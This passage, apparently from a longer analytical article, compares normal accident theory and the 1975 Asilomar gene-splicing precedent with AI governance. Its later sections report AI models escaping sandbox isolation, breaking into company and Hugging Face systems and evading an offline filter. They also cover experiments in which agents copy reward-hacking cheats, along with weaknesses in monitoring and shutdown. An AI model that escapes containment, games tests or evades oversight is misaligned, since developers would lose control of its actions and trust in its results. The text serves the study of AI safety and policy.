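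The closest case to a system accident was probably the escape of foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright, England, in 2007. A research institute and a vaccine company there shared old drains. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the pipes into waterlogged soil, which construction trucks then carried toward nearby farms. Several failures interacted through a shared component, much as Perrow describes. But managers had known for years that the drains needed work, so by the standard he applied to Love Canal and Seveso, Pirbright was a component failure. This virus was not a product of gene splicing either.

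A Chatham House study published in 2023 and a companion review in *The Lancet Microbe* found 309 laboratory infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021. About half of the infections came from a single type of *Salmonella*. The researchers relied on published reports, which surely miss many cases. Their total is about 14 infections a year for the whole world, while Camp Detrick alone recorded about 17 a year over its 25 years. Safety has improved since then, and Detrick handled unusually infectious agents, but it is hard to believe that one base had more infections than the whole world does now. The count also cannot give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many people worked with each pathogen or for how long.

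Laboratory workers have caught engineered strains of vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine, usually through needle injuries, but these infections have not started an epidemic. The origin of COVID-19 is a much larger uncertainty. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that the available evidence favored a spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared. A leak would be evidence about the risks of gene splicing mainly if the virus had been engineered, in which case it would be the technology's first catastrophe.

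### Vague categories and better designs

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, credit Perrow with identifying complexity and coupling as sources of risk, but call the definitions vague and the classification of industries arbitrary. They point out that nuclear weapons are in the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart but none has ever detonated by accident, while mining is much lower on the chart and has a terrible safety record. Perrow can reply that he predicted a type of accident and never said it would be frequent, but this leaves few observations that could count against his theory. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and that its loose concepts make it unclear which ones.

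Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have placed some systems on the chart by working backward from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. He could not have done that with recombinant DNA, which had not had any, so its place on the chart was even less well supported. He thought researchers should test the scheme on new systems with more rigorous concepts, and he later cited a study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that did roughly this for chemical plants and supported the theory. Researchers doing a similar test of gene splicing would have to rate particular experiments, perhaps by whether the host can live outdoors, how readily it passes on genes, and how soon anyone would detect an escape.

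Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow confused natural processes with the systems that people design around them. A nuclear reaction may be tightly coupled, but engineers can control it with reactors that are more or less forgiving. Similarly, bacteria multiply naturally, but biologists choose which bacteria to use in gene splicing.

Leveson and colleagues therefore criticize Perrow's pessimism. He argued that safety devices add complexity, but they reply that backups and protective devices are among the least effective ways to make a system safe, and that it is better to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Weakened hosts are a good example, and on ordinary gene splicing their argument is stronger than Perrow's. But the hazard cannot always be removed. Someone who studies how a dangerous virus spreads may need the virus itself, and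 a microbe designed to clean up oil has to survive outdoors.

Another of their examples shows a gap in Perrow's definition of an accident. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although none of its parts had failed. Its legs produced a normal signal as they unfolded, and the software, working as specified, interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. An engineered organism could likewise do harm while every gene and piece of equipment worked as intended. Perrow's theory would not cover this case because it starts from failures.

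### Accidents caused by mistaken knowledge

The sociologist Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, describes a kind of accident that fits gene splicing better. In 1988 an 18-foot strip of the fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands. Boeing had divided the plane's skin into small panels so that a tear would stop safely, and it allowed for tears of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that tiny cracks formed around rivets and believed that inspectors would find them long before they grew that large, but a row of these cracks joined up almost at once.

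Boeing had tested the design by pressurizing half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number it expected in service. But it tested a new, properly bonded section in a dry laboratory, whereas the aircraft that failed was 19 years old, poorly bonded, and had spent years in warm, salty air. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because people had good reasons for a mistaken belief. Such accidents are more likely with innovative technologies, and they tend to recur because every copy of the design contains the same mistake. Engineers also learn from them, whereas they learned little about valves from the odd combination of failures at Three Mile Island.

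Much of Perrow's argument about DNA is about this kind of accident. His claim that nobody knows how a new organism will behave concerns missing knowledge, and does not require several failures to interact. Downer also helps explain the limits of the K-12 tests. The chairman of the 1977 Falmouth conference warned that antibiotics, starvation, diet and low stomach acid can all affect whether bacteria settle in the gut, and called for more tests that took these into account. Tests on most volunteers leave out such conditions, just as Boeing's tests of a new fuselage in a dry laboratory left out the conditions that aircraft meet in service.

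Gene splicing has produced at least one epistemic accident, though it harmed only patients. In trials in Paris and London that began around 2000, doctors used engineered viruses to put a working gene into the blood-forming cells of 20 boys with a fatal immune disorder. Most of the boys benefited, but five developed leukemia and one of them died. The added DNA had switched on genes that promote cancer. Researchers had known this could happen but thought it very unlikely. As Downer would expect, the harm recurred and led researchers to redesign the viruses.

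An experiment reported in 2001 came closer to what Perrow feared. Australian researchers trying to make an infectious contraceptive for mice added a gene to a mouse virus and unexpectedly made it lethal even to many vaccinated animals. This was not an accident, since the virus did not escape and does not infect people, but competent scientists had made an organism more dangerous without meaning to. Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, but learning from accidents is much less acceptable when the first one could cause an epidemic.

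### Mirror bacteria and the rules on pathogens

The closest current case to Perrow's warning is mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had hoped to make such cells, warned in *Science* that these bacteria might evade many of the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect them either. The group thought that making one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe.

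This would be an almost pure example of an eco-system accident. Davis's reassurances about K-12 do not apply, because mirror bacteria have not evolved in nature and might escape much of the competition that ordinary strains face. Mirror cells might starve because they could not use most food, but the group concluded that some could probably live on nutrients that have no left or right form. The strategy that Morone and Woodhouse admired is also hard to use here. Scientists can study mirror molecules and ordinary immune systems, but the decisive test would require an actual mirror bacterium.

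Mirror bacteria would belong with the technologies to abandon on Perrow's two policy axes, because the possible harm is enormous and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. Stich's objection to banning things because they *could* go wrong is weaker here, since the warning is based on specific biological reasons and a ban would sacrifice few benefits. Scientists disagree on the harder question of how much of the research leading up to a mirror cell to restrict.

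US policy has been less settled for pathogens that already exist. After the CDC incidents of 2014, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced case-by-case review. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and told agencies to suspend it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. The order also called for a plan to cover research done without federal money, which the NIH guidelines of 1976 had left to voluntary compliance.

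## The recombinant DNA comparison in AI governance

Some writers on AI cite Asilomar as a case in which scientists dealt with a danger before it hurt anyone. Others cite normal accident theory, usually with reactors or large organizations in mind. Perrow's pages on DNA, which cover both subjects, seem to have played no part in either discussion, and Perrow himself did not connect them to AI.

### Asilomar as a precedent

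The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a long study of the conference. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) asked how much Asilomar resembled efforts to prepare for AI, how well it had worked, and what those efforts could learn from it. Grace started from the features that make AI safety work look unlikely to succeed: the problem is unfamiliar, few leading scientists are worried, the prediction is complicated, the remedies help only if the danger is real, there is little feedback, and the work starts fifteen or more years in advance. If Asilomar had shared these features and still succeeded, AI safety work would look more likely to succeed.

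Grace judged gene splicing only partly comparable to AI, and less novel as a risk. A new microbe resembles a mutant or a species brought from another continent, and people would still use gloves and quarantine against it, whereas nobody has a ready policy for total unemployment or rule by machines. The two risks seemed about equally hard to assess. Concern about gene splicing had more support from eminent scientists. Three of the five organizers of Asilomar won Nobel Prizes, although the laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg and the future laureate Stanley Cohen voted against the final statement.

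The gap in scientific support has since narrowed. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The two fields still differ in how they are funded. Grace lists the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that seemed to matter at Asilomar, along with the risk of legal liability and the prospect of legislation. The NIH could make its guidelines a condition of its grants, but private companies pay for the largest AI training runs, so no public funder has the same leverage over those companies.

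In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, held its Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar. The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements that each had the support of at least 90 percent of the participants. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that systems that improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled. Others cover weapons and sharing the wealth that AI creates. The principles are broader than the 1975 statement but much less specific, and they have no equivalent of its containment levels for different kinds of experiment.

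In March 2023, the same institute proposed something closer to the 1974 moratorium. It published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies paused. Biologists met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary, and they discussed AI mainly for its possible uses in biology, such as helping people design proteins or pathogens.

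Some scholars doubt that Asilomar was a good model even for biology. The organizers were regulating their own work, and they set an agenda that, as Grace notes, explicitly left out military uses and the genetic engineering of people. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, writing about gene editing in 2015, objected that this had reduced a public question to one of laboratory safety, on which scientists were the natural authorities. The objection is stronger for AI, because much of the worry concerns misuse, lost jobs and the power of a few companies, and a meeting of developers modeled on the 1975 conference would skip these issues. Such a meeting would be better suited to the narrower problem of models escaping during training.

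### Normal accidents in AI systems

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, made the early case for "normal AI accidents" in a 2018 paper. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), he argued that even narrow AI applications are prone to such accidents because they are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, and their designers are racing each other and have goals besides safety. Opacity and speed correspond fairly well to Perrow's complexity and coupling. Racing explains why people would run a dangerous system, but not why the system fails. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, by Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, also applied Perrow's framework and warned that AI systems were already highly complex and becoming more so.

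Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, was more hopeful. He argued that in high-risk uses the people and the AI must work together as a high-reliability organization, a group that does dangerous work with very few accidents, such as an aircraft carrier's crew. Perrow would have doubted that better organization was enough. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) restates the difficulty as a trade-off, in which decentralizing a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, and centralizing does the reverse.

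Recent work draws more on Leveson's engineering approach than on Perrow's chart. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, recommends identifying hazardous states and redesigning the system to remove or control them. It argues that many approaches to AI safety confuse making a system safer with making it work better. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed written, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe. It warned that "emergent complexity" would make it hard for these to be as rigorous as those for aviation or for nuclear power, a technology Perrow thought too complex to keep.

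An incident in July 2026 had some features of a normal accident. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a single internal service for software packages gave the models both a route to the internet and a message board for agents that were supposed to be separate. This shared service was a common-mode connection in Perrow's sense. However, the incident doesn't fit the theory neatly because the models were actively looking for a way through, unlike a failed component such as a stuck valve.

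The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that unwanted behavior spread among the agents through the message board, but says the strength of the effect is unclear. Agents that found the board were probably already exploring ways to cheat. Separating the board's influence from what the agents were already inclined to do would require a controlled experiment.

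### An experiment on cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of one OpenAI model. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it deliberately wrote code that produced the wrong answer in order to pass.

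When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check labeled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

These figures show how badly the assumption of independence can fail. If four agents each cheated independently 7 percent of the time, the chance that all four did so would be

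0.07^4 ≈ 1 in 42,000.

If instead the first cheats 7 percent of the time and the other three each copy an accepted cheat 94 percent of the time, the chance is

0.07 × 0.94^3 ≈ 1 in 17.

The calculation is not Vaid's, and it is rough because the two rates come from different experiments.

The automatic check was a safeguard that made matters worse, as Perrow would have expected. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent with the addition of a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Rejecting the cheat from the start helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too, perhaps because even a rejected cheat shows how to cheat. The effect of warnings from honest agents depended on timing. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the check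 had already accepted it, which suggests that acceptance removed most of what Perrow calls slack.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors, without labels. One cheater and 64 honest agents were planted in every network. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds; when they posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. This last comparison is weaker than the others because agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbors.

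The results are good evidence that connected agents can be tightly coupled. They are weaker evidence about complexity, because one known failure repeated, rather than several different failures combining. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. But The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread that began with an agent's own discovery, in a group whose shared library automatically stored every proof a checker accepted.

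The cheating also did not spread to every problem or model. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. The choice of model may therefore matter in much the same way as the choice of host did in gene splicing.

### How far the comparison holds

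In both fields, people had to judge the danger before any catastrophe had happened. But Perrow had only scientists' fears to go on, while AI developers now have a growing list of real escapes and break-ins. These incidents are closer to the 17 chemical releases that Perrow compared with Bhopal. They show that barriers fail, but not how often a failure would lead to disaster.

Developers are the main experts in both cases as well. In the 1970s, knowledge of recombinant DNA was spread across universities and a public agency set the rules, while knowledge of the strongest AI models is concentrated in a few companies. Outsiders do have some access, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations of the July incident.

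The comparison is weakest on containment. AI developers have a good equivalent of physical containment in the sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a model can reach, but no good equivalent of the weakened host. The obvious candidate is alignment, training a model to behave as its developers intend, but OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. A capable model can also search for leaks, whereas a bacterium finds one by chance. Test results go out of date faster for AI, because a barrier that held one model may not hold a stronger successor. K-12 changed little from year to year, so the results of feeding it to volunteers stayed useful.

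Scarce computing power, by contrast, makes the largest AI models easier to stop than microbes. A microbe finds its own food, while these models need expensive chips that few organizations own, so their operators can stop them by cutting off the hardware. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes part of the good safety record of nuclear power and aviation to the concentration of risk in relatively few, competently run facilities. AI training is similarly concentrated. But this protection has limits. In July the models attacked outside systems without moving to other computers. Once a company publishes a model, anyone with enough hardware can run it, and nobody can recall the copies. Vaid's experiments also show that a behavior can spread between agents without any model copying itself.

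The same article finds that societies have managed the risks of scientific research better than those of technologies already in use, and that broad, loosely defined capabilities are among the hardest to control. It draws on the historian David Collingridge, who argued that people at first know too little about a new technology to control it well, and that by the time they know enough, too many interests depend on it. In 1975 gene splicing had no products, so a delay held up researchers and deprived patients of some possible future treatments. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for unreleased models than for released AI products.

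Competition encourages haste in both fields, but AI companies have acknowledged this pressure in writing. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI said it might adjust its safety standards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Perrow's reply about Japan has the same gap when applied to AI, because a rival's unsafe model could still harm everyone.

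### The 1974 moratorium and the 2026 pause

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped work on its most capable models until October 1. It had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, after the July incident.

| | 1974 moratorium | September 2026 pause |
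|---|---|---|
| Reason | A feared hazard with no known harm | An actual escape from a restricted environment |
| Who stopped | Biologists worldwide, at a committee's request | One company |
| What stopped | Two kinds of experiment | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
| Length | About seven months | Eleven days |
| Basis for restarting | Safeguards agreed at an international conference | The company's own fixes and tests |

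The biologists gave up more time on weaker evidence, and they did it together. AI companies would find a joint pause harder to arrange, partly for legal reasons. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit when he backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development.

The September escape caused no reported harm, but the response went wrong. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30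 minutes.

OpenAI described its new rules in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, frontier training now runs without internet access, inside three layers of isolation, and the company's strongest models continually try to break out. A central "Control Room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their programs. If the Control Room fails, the output also stops. This is better than adding another alarm because the system stays safe when the safeguard fails.

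Models must pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Like the NIH's scheme, this arrangement ties precautions to the type of work. But models become less isolated as they advance. Once employees use a model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring, safeguards whose strength is harder to measure.

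### Two kinds of advice

People who regard Asilomar as a success, as Morone and Woodhouse did, would approve of much of this. The people with the best understanding of the technology design the precautions and can revise them quickly. Safety cases would strengthen the approach by making developers write down why they think a run is safe, so that others can check their reasoning.

A follower of Perrow would ask why the company gets to decide when to restart. On this view, competition and the cost of delay will weaken any standard a developer sets for itself, and an outside authority should have the power to forbid some uses altogether. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists measures in this spirit, such as keeping AI out of important social functions and limiting its autonomy or speed. These measures directly reduce complexity and coupling, which adding another monitor would not do.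 They would also deprive users of some of the benefits that make AI worth having, a loss that Perrow's own policy chart would include.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for public institutions that can evaluate models before release, and for governments to change incentives so that companies can slow down together. This outside control goes beyond the 1975 model, but it still leaves companies a large say in the pace of development.

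The choice between the two approaches depends partly on how well safety tests carry over from one model to the next. If they do carry over well, regulators can relax the rules as the NIH did. If each new level of ability brings behavior that earlier tests could not have revealed, a long series of successful tests is a poor reason to relax the rules, and the case for outside limits is stronger.
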